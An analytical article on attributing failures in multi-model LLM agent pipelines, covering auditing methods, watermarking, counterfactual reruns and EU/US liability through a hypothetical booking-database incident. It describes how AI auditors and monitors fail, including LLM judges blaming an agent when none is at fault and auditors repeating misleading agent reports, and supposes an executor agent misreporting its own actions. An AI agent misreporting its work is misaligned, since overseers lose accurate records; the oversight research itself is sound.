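Most failures in Du and Chen's experiment with live models had more than one cause. A planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school mathematics problems, and the aggregator had a declared duty to combine the solvers' answers by a fixed rule. A solver and the aggregator were joint causes in 138 of 145 failures. The proportion is partly a result of the design, because an agent with a duty to prevent an error counts as a cause whenever it fails to do so. A mixed pipeline with a frontier model as final reviewer has the same structure.

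Du and Chen measured how far each method's grades were from the true ones. A language-model judge that named one culprit had an error of 0.589. Audita's error was 0.170 when it could see the correct answers and 0.159 when it couldn't, a difference well within the variation between test sets. The true grades follow the same definition of responsibility that Audita computes, which favours Audita over a judge that can only name one culprit.

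A separate test used 300 simulated accidents in which no agent was at fault. Audita never named an agent, while the judges named one in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. A deployer who asks a model which agent caused a failure should expect it to name one even when none did.

Audita's advantage depends on rerunning the task. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita found the right step 32.1% of the time, and three ordinary judges scored between 25.5% and 33.7%. Exact reruns also require fixed model weights and controlled servers. If the supplier hosts the frontier model, the deployer has to do many reruns and compare rates.

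### Counting repairs and damage

To learn whether a later model usually catches an earlier one's mistakes, a deployer has to study successful runs as well as failed ones, because failed runs show only the errors that no later step repaired. Barrak (2025) studied both in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, using multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question with the planner's answer in view, and a critic could revise the result. Barrak counted a repair when a stage turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a harm when it did the opposite.

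The study ran eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old models. Its published repair and harm rates match the counts for one of its three question sets, AGIEval, which gives 2,104 runs. On those, the answers changed as follows:

| Stage | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Right answers damaged | Wrong answers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | None | None | None | 377 |
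| Executor | 377 | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 | 19 | 228 |

The later stages made 179 repairs and damaged 30 answers, so on balance they helped a great deal.

The published repair rates for individual models are easy to misread because they divide repairs by all answers, including those that were already right. By that measure, Claude's rate as an executor was 10.0%, about eight times Gemini's 1.3%. Gemini mostly followed strong planners, so it received only about 74 wrong answers and repaired 10 of them (14%), while Claude received about 161 and repaired 79 (49%). As a share of wrong answers, Claude's repair rate was therefore about three and a half times Gemini's. These estimates assume that each planner made equally many mistakes in each arrangement.

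Barrak attributes each final error to the earliest stage whose mistake was never fixed. By that rule, at least 198 of the 228 wrong answers, or 87%, began with the planner, but a better planner would not necessarily have prevented them. In one pair of arrangements, Gemini was both executor and critic and only the planner differed. There were 25 wrong answers with Claude as planner, at least 21 of them attributable to Claude under the rule, and there were still 17 with Gemini as planner.

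A deployer needs to know whether another available model would have done better at that step. Giving the executor the correct answer might have fixed nearly all 25 cases, but no model on the market gives the correct answer every time. Barrak's counts also require known right answers, which a deployer has for test questions but seldom for live work.

### When the auditor repeats the report

An investigator may receive reports written by the agents instead of a full trace, especially when several companies run parts of the pipeline. Arslan tested how well another model investigates from such reports. Six agents handled successive stages of a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. Arslan inserted a defect at one of the first five stages or left the records clean. Each agent filed a report, which could include a line naming the suspected origin of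 a defect.

The auditor almost never raised a problem on its own. In 7,996 clean cases where no agent reported anything, it made no allegations. But when an agent raised a false alarm in a clean case, the auditor named an innocent party 34.4% of the time if the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and 62.6% if they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

The auditor did little better with real defects that the agents had misdiagnosed. When none of the GPT-4.1 Mini agents had named the true origin, the auditor found it in 4.1% of cases when it read their reports and in 60.3% when it read the original documents. Arslan then deleted only the line naming the suspected origin from the reports. The table shows how often each auditor found the true origin in cases where no agent had named it.

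| Auditor | GPT-4.1 Mini agents, with and without the line | Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, with and without the line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 4.1% and 45.2% | 8.7% and 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.0% and 28.1% | 16.0% and 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.5% and 52.5% | 46.0% and 76.5% |

A stronger auditor therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem. GPT-5 did worse than the much smaller Qwen model once the line was gone.

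Deleting the line has a cost when the agents are right. With GPT-4.1 Mini agents, Qwen's accuracy in those cases fell from 70.5% to 55.7%. If p is the share of failures in which no agent names the true origin, deletion helps when

41.2p > 14.7(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 26%. In a second simulation, based on a software supply chain, deletion helped even more and had no clear cost. Both settings are artificial, so a deployer should estimate p from its own past failures.

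This matters for any pipeline in which the cheap model writes the incident report. Suppose the executor corrupts the bookings and then reports that it followed the advisor's recommendation. A frontier model that reviews this report will probably agree, and if the advice is encrypted, the reviewer can't check the report against the original. If the executor doesn't notice the damage, its report won't mention a problem, and the reviewer will probably find nothing. Some cheap models are particularly unlikely to notice. Arslan screened seven others on defective cases, and three of them raised no alarm in 300 calls each.

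The deployer can avoid much of this by first giving the auditor only the tool calls, results and file changes, and showing it the executor's explanation after it has given its conclusion. The investigator can then look where the conclusion and the explanation disagree.

### When only the final text is left

Sometimes no trace is available, because someone has copied the answer into an email or a supplier won't release its logs. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose embedding each agent's identity in the text as the agent writes it.

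Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible next token a score. Their method slightly raises some scores and lowers others in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key and the preceding words. A reader can't see the pattern, but an auditor who holds the keys can test for it. For each agent a, the auditor calculates

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)],

where xⱼ(a) measures how well the token at position j fits agent a's pattern, and w is the number of tokens in a sliding window. The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch. A lasting change in its lead over the runner-up marks the point where another agent began to write.

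Nian and colleagues report accurate results even after they removed the agents' names, scrambled the boundaries between messages or redacted parts of the text. But every agent has to embed a signal as it writes, so the method can't trace text that was written without one. It also needs control over token scores, so the supplier of a hosted frontier model would have to cooperate.

Even when the method works, it identifies which agent wrote the text, which may not be the agent that determined its content. In an advisor pipeline, the executor restates the advice in its own words, so the text carries the executor's signal. Nian and colleagues also note that the order in which agents' writing appears in the final text needn't match how the agents communicated. In the date bug, the auditor could establish that the small model wrote the message to customers, but would learn nothing about the search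 at step 12.

### Rerunning from a suspected step

With a full trace and a copy of the system, the investigator can run a branching test from the suspected step. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that claims about why an agent failed need this kind of evidence, because reading a transcript can't separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it.

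The restart has to reproduce the original situation, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that restoring the files may not be enough. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, restored each one and continued with a fixed program instead of a model. The restored files were identical to the originals, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Restoring that position removed every difference.

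The investigator has to compare an unedited restart with the original run, step by step. Comparing the copies with one another or checking the final grade would have missed the problem, because the copies agreed in all 24 states and the grade never changed.

The restart also has to come before the executor corrupts the bookings. Otherwise, correcting the transcript while leaving the database damaged creates a situation that could never have occurred.

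A rerun is worth its cost when

(chance that it changes the decision) × (loss avoided by the better decision) > cost of the rerun.

For the date bug, 20 runs with the original model and 20 with a replacement would cost less than $10 at the earlier estimate of $0.22 per run. Most of the expense is staff time, which might bring the total to $400 if rebuilding the database and checking the restart takes half a day. If the reruns have a 30% chance of changing the decision, they are worth doing when a wrong decision would cost more than about $1,300. That would justify them for double refunds but not for a typo on a web page.

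A rerun isn't worth doing if the supplier has retired or updated the model, because it would test the model's successor. It also isn't worth doing if the log shows that the advisor call failed and the executor then deleted a table, because the deployer should block deletions made without advice whatever the result.

### A procedure for an investigator

1. Save the trace, the files and a copy of the database before anyone repairs them. Ask suppliers for their records at once, because they may delete them within weeks.

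2. Check that the agent really failed. Hu, Shukla and Huang, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, point out that an ambiguous task, an unreliable test or a broken environment can produce the same result as an agent's mistake.

3. Write down the outcome to explain, such as "the database stored wrong dates after the repair". Work backwards from it to the state-changing action that produced it, then to the information behind that action. Several visible defects may have one source. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, illustrates a case in which one planning error lies behind four of them.

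4. List the possible decisive steps. Include things that didn't happen, such as a consultation that the executor skipped or a reviewer's failure to object. At every handoff, compare what the model received with what it did.

5. Give an automated tool the raw trace without the agents' own explanations, and read the steps it picks along with their neighbours. Don't accept its answer as a verdict.

6. Estimate whether a rerun would pay. If it wouldn't, record the most likely cause as unconfirmed and choose a fix that would help under each plausible explanation.

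7. If it would, restart in a sandbox with email and payments disconnected. Run the unedited version first, then replace the suspected step, about 20 times each. If no single replacement changes the outcome, try replacing two steps together.

8. Have a person decide the cause and record the evidence for it: a rerun, a reading of the trace, or only an agent's report. If the evidence doesn't distinguish between two models, name both.

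## Dividing responsibility among the parties

A model can't refund a customer or appear before a regulator, so even when it's clear which model took the decisive step, someone has to decide which of the people and organisations behind the pipeline should answer for it. There are usually five: the supplier of the cheap model, the supplier of the strong model, the router vendor, the deployer, and any person who approves actions.

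### One wrong change and five parties

Suppose the booking company has fixed the date bug in its code and now has to correct the stored dates. The bug damaged 12,000 bookings, all made after a certain software release. The strong model advises moving those dates back by one day. The cheap model writes a command that omits the release condition and moves the dates of all 60,000 bookings. The harness holds the command for a safety check, but the router classifies the check as a simple yes-or-no question and sends it to the cheap tier, where a model approves the command. An employee then sees the prompt "Correct booking dates?" and clicks to allow the command.

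The command repairs the 12,000 damaged bookings and damages 48,000 correct ones. Before anyone notices, 2,000 customers arrive to find no room. Rehousing them costs $120 each, or $240,000 in all.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it typically promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model's supplier | Each request to its model, or nothing if the deployer runs an open-weight model itself | The model and, if it hosts the model, how its servers run it | A working service, with no guarantee that an answer is correct |
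| Strong model's supplier | The transcript up to each consultation, and its own advice | The model, its safety fallbacks, and whether the deployer can read the advice | Advice or an error code |
| Router vendor | The request, the score and the route | The classifier and its default settings | Lower cost at a stated average quality |
| Deployer | The trace, the database and the complaints, but not hidden reasoning or encrypted advice | The choice of suppliers, the permissions, the routing rules and the decision to launch | To customers, a correct booking |
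| Human approver | Whatever the harness displays | Whether this one action goes ahead | To the employer, reasonable care |

### The case against each party

The cheap model wrote the faulty command, and only its supplier can retrain it. A supplier that pays nothing for such errors has less reason to fix them. But the booking company chose a model it knew to be weaker and gave it permission to change the whole table. The company could have tested the model on similar commands first, while the supplier knew nothing about the 12,000 bookings. This argument against the company fails if the supplier changed the model after such tests without telling its customers, because the tests would not have covered the version the company used.

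The strong model gave correct advice and had no tools to carry it out. It would be a lot to expect a short answer to include the exact command or a warning to count the affected rows first, though one could argue that a weaker model needed them. The supplier is easier to fault over the evidence. If it returned the advice encrypted, the company can't show whether the advice included the condition about the release, and the supplier may have deleted its own copy. The supplier would then have a poor claim to the benefit of the doubt, because it made the record unreadable.

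The router sent a safety check to the cheap tier, although people ask for safety checks when an error would matter. The vendor can reply that its product is meant to save money, that the check looked easy, and that the company could have written a rule sending every check to the strong model. This defence is fair if the router scores only complexity, but weaker if it also scores stakes, as Cloudflare's classifier does according to InfoQ.

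The deployer chose every component, keeps the savings, and could have prevented the failure at little cost. One strong-model check per task, at the extra 8 cents given earlier, would cost $1,600 a year for 20,000 tasks. That is worth paying if it prevents one $240,000 failure every 150 years. The deployer can object that it has no way to inspect a supplier's model or notice every change to it, but in this case it controlled the permission, the routing rule and the wording of the prompt.

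The employee had the authority to stop the command. But the prompt didn't mention that the command would change 60,000 rows, so even a careful person would have had to query the database to find out. Most testers in Anthropic's study failed to reject even a clearly dangerous command. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea". Blaming the approver is fair only if the prompt showed the scale of the change and the employer allowed time to review it.

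In this case, no party is naturally responsible for ensuring that the command matches the advice. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in the protocols that agents use to call tools and delegate work. The paper compiled 35 records of who is responsible for a control and whether the protocol's software enforces it. Only one security-relevant control had both a responsible party and working enforcement. In 18 of the 32 gaps, the specification assigned responsibility for the control, but the software had no mechanism to enforce it.

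The gaps were worst where components meet. Zheng and colleagues modelled eight combinations of protocols and used a program to search for sequences of events that break a rule. It found violations of 30 of 43 security requirements that crossed the boundary between components. No protocol made anyone responsible for the software that joins the components. The study didn't cover routers, but the harness in a mixed pipeline occupies the same position as that software, and in the booking case the deployer runs the harness.

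### What suppliers leave to the deployer

In their documentation, suppliers leave much of the oversight to the deployer. Anthropic, for example, expects the deployer to detect refusals and to have people review high-stakes changes.

In 2025, the standard business terms of Anthropic and OpenAI also made customers responsible for judging whether an output suited their use. The terms limited most claims against the supplier to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months.

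Such a limit gives little protection to a company that built its pipeline to save money. Suppose the booking company runs 20,000 tasks a year at the earlier estimate of $0.22 each, with 78% of the money going to the strong model's supplier. It pays that supplier about $3,400 a year and the cheap model's supplier about $1,000. Even if both accepted full blame, the company could recover at most $4,400, less than 2% of its loss. If it had used the strong model for everything, it would have paid $20,200 a year, and the limit would have been more than four times as high.

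### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and a booking website's coding agent almost certainly isn't one. The same design would be high-risk if an emergency department used it to rank waiting patients, because the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Suppose the strong model recommends raising one patient's priority, the cheap model changes another patient's record, and the router sends the safety check to the cheap tier. The first patient waits too long and suffers an injury.

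The EU AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name (definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*). A deployer uses a system under its own authority (definition in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*). A hospital that assembles its own pipeline and runs it under its own name would be both.

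A different rule in the Act's current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, has the same result. Anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The hospital would then owe a provider's duties for the whole pipeline, whichever model handles a given step.

Suppliers also have duties under a written agreement that the provider of a high-risk system must make with any third party supplying a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, added AI models to the list of supplies covered and made breaches punishable by fines. The model suppliers and the router vendor would therefore each need such an agreement with the hospital. An open-source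 router is exempt. An agreement is still required for an open-weight general-purpose model, but the article doesn't specify who would sign it if the hospital had just downloaded the model.

When a customer turns a supplier's finished AI system into a high-risk one, the supplier must also disclose known limitations and failure modes and allow access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not make that change. One sentence in the terms could therefore leave the hospital without information about how the system fails, although the separate duty to make a written agreement would remain.

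The logging rules don't expressly require logs to name the model. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. It sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, and those contents don't include the model's name. A regulator could reasonably argue that a multi-model log without model names isn't traceable enough, but the article doesn't settle the question.

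The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". So the hospital could comply with that rule even if the strong model's supplier had deleted the only readable copy of the advice.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, covers their ability to override an output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A nurse who sees only "Update patient record?" can stop the change but cannot tell that it affects the wrong patient. In this case, the hospital is at fault because it designed the prompt.

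These high-risk duties will take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The Regulation doesn't make clear whether a new model counts as a significant design change, which a hospital that replaces its executor every few months would need to know.

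The articles discussed here also don't address a system whose model changes from step to step. The closest concept is a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Ordinary routing probably isn't one if the hospital assessed a fixed set of models together with the rules for choosing between them, but an unannounced switch to a model outside that set might be.

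Forthcoming EU guidelines may clarify how responsibility is divided. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses how often AI systems change, and reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on duties along the value chain. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both among the European Commission's plans for 2026. The Digital Omnibus does mention agentic AI, but under "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes that describe which systems an assessment body is qualified to examine.

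### Compensation in Europe and the United States

The EU's Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate an injured person and applies whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the makers of a defective product and of a defective component can both be liable. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence.

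In the hospital case, the patient could claim against the hospital, because the Directive treats an organisation that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. The patient could also claim against the cheap model's supplier or the router vendor if its component was defective. Each liable party can owe the patient the full amount, and the parties then divide it among themselves.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. Under this test, a single mistake wouldn't necessarily make the cheap model defective. A router vendor can foresee that customers will connect weak models, so a router that sends safety checks to them may be easier to call defective than a cheap model that makes the mistakes expected of such models.

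The Directive also makes it easier for the patient to prove a claim. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the defendant doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the patient has shown that it is likely. A pipeline with several models and a poor log is a good example of such complexity. Product Law Perspective (2026) points out that no contract can exclude or limit liability to the injured person.

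The Directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally, so the booking customers couldn't use it to claim for a missed hotel night. They would have to rely on their contract with the booking company. The Directive also has no specific rule for systems that switch models, but this matters less because an injured person can claim against the maker of the whole product without first showing which model acted.

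The United States has no general equivalent of these two laws, but two narrower rules are relevant to the case. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The booking company therefore couldn't blame the harm on the cheap model acting alone, though it could still dispute causation or argue that the router vendor was partly at fault.

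Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Commission could use it against the booking company for telling customers that their dates were correct without checking, or against a router vendor that advertised protection for high-stakes steps but didn't provide it. Neither of the American rules mentions a system that switches between models.

### How much of the chain survives

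Whatever the law, someone has to reconstruct the chain from the harmful action back to the person who started the task. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose two measures of how well a log allows this:

- attribution completeness, the share of relevant actions whose whole chain an auditor can recover
- attribution chain depth, the average number of links recovered per action, counting back from the action and stopping at the first gap

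The table applies them to the booking case. It counts the strong model as recovered only if the log shows what it advised.

| Action | True chain | Links | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database change | Executor, strong model, engineer who started the task | 3 | 1, because the advice is encrypted |
| Safety check | Cheap checker, router, engineer | 3 | 1, because the log omits the routing decision |
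| Approval | Employee, engineer | 2 | 2 |

Attribution completeness is only one in three, or 33%, although all three actions appear in the log and a simple count would put its coverage at 100%. The average depth is (1 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.3 links out of a possible 2.7. If the harness also recorded the routing decision, completeness would rise to 67% and depth to 2.0. Completeness would reach 100% only if the company could also read the advice.

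A single missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the company requires a strong model to review every bulk change to the database. If the log doesn't record which model reviewed each change, nobody can tell from the log whether the company followed the rule, even if it records many other events. Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this point.

Companies in a dispute also have to trust each other's logs. Nian and colleagues grade logs from level 0, where someone could alter an entry unnoticed, to level 3, where digital signatures let an outsider verify the record. Signing a log after the dispute has begun can't prove that nobody changed it earlier. Aegis, which Nian and colleagues developed, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. This adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to go without signed records.

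Aegis recovers only part of the chain, since it captures the immediate executor more reliably than whoever delegated the work. Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on how complete a chain should be, and they haven't yet measured all of these properties together on one deployed system. Combining partial logs from several companies also remains an open problem. Written reports from each party are a poor substitute for those logs. Arslan found that an auditor mostly repeats the accusations in such reports.

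### Who should answer

The simplest rule is to hold the deployer responsible for everything. This works well in the booking case. Customers can claim against one company without knowing what a router is, and the cost falls on the party that could have prevented the failure for $1,600 a year.

The same rule looks unfair if the company had tested its executor thoroughly and the supplier then replaced it with a weaker model without notice. The company would pay for losses caused by a change it couldn't see. The supplier would lose at most a year's fees and would have little reason to warn the next customer.

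A rule that assigns responsibility to whoever controls the decisive step works better for the silent switch, because the supplier controlled the change. It works worse for the original case, which has more than one decisive step. Either a correct command or a successful safety check would have prevented the damage. Both steps would get the full grade of 1 on Du and Chen's scale of responsibility, so the scale gives no way to divide $240,000 between them.

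It is also unclear what counts as control. The supplier determines how well the executor writes commands, but the company determines whether the executor may run them. Under a control test, customers would have to wait for an investigation to learn whom to claim against, and automated methods for finding the faulty step often pick the wrong one. Control is therefore a poor test for the customer's claim, but a useful one when the companies later divide the cost among themselves.

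The remaining approach is to share responsibility by contract, so the parties can agree in advance who bears which risk and adjust the price to match. But with liability limits like those in the 2025 terms, the booking company would still bear at least 98% of the loss if the two model suppliers were the only others at fault. A small deployer also has little power to negotiate with a frontier supplier.

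Sharing responsibility may also lead each party to rely on the others to raise the alarm. Arslan tested a version of this by comparing AI agents told they were individually responsible with agents told they shared responsibility. The experiment didn't support the prediction that sharing would do more harm as the number of companies in the chain grew. It tested only how agents respond to instructions, so it is weak evidence about how companies behave.

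A deployer can combine the three approaches. It should answer to customers for the whole pipeline and use its contracts to recover the cost of failures that only a supplier could have prevented or documented, such as changing a model without notice, misreporting which model answered, or withholding a record that an investigation needs. For these failures, the contract should tie the limit on claims to the possible loss rather than the fees.

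In the booking case, the company would still bear nearly all of the $240,000. The strong model's advice was correct, the cheap model's mistake was typical of cheap models, and the router vendor would owe something only if it had promised to recognise high-stakes steps. The employee should owe nothing, because the screen didn't show what was wrong. If a supplier caps its liability at a year's fees, the company can look for insurance that covers losses above the cap. If it can't get any, it should not use that supplier's model for steps whose failure it couldn't afford.
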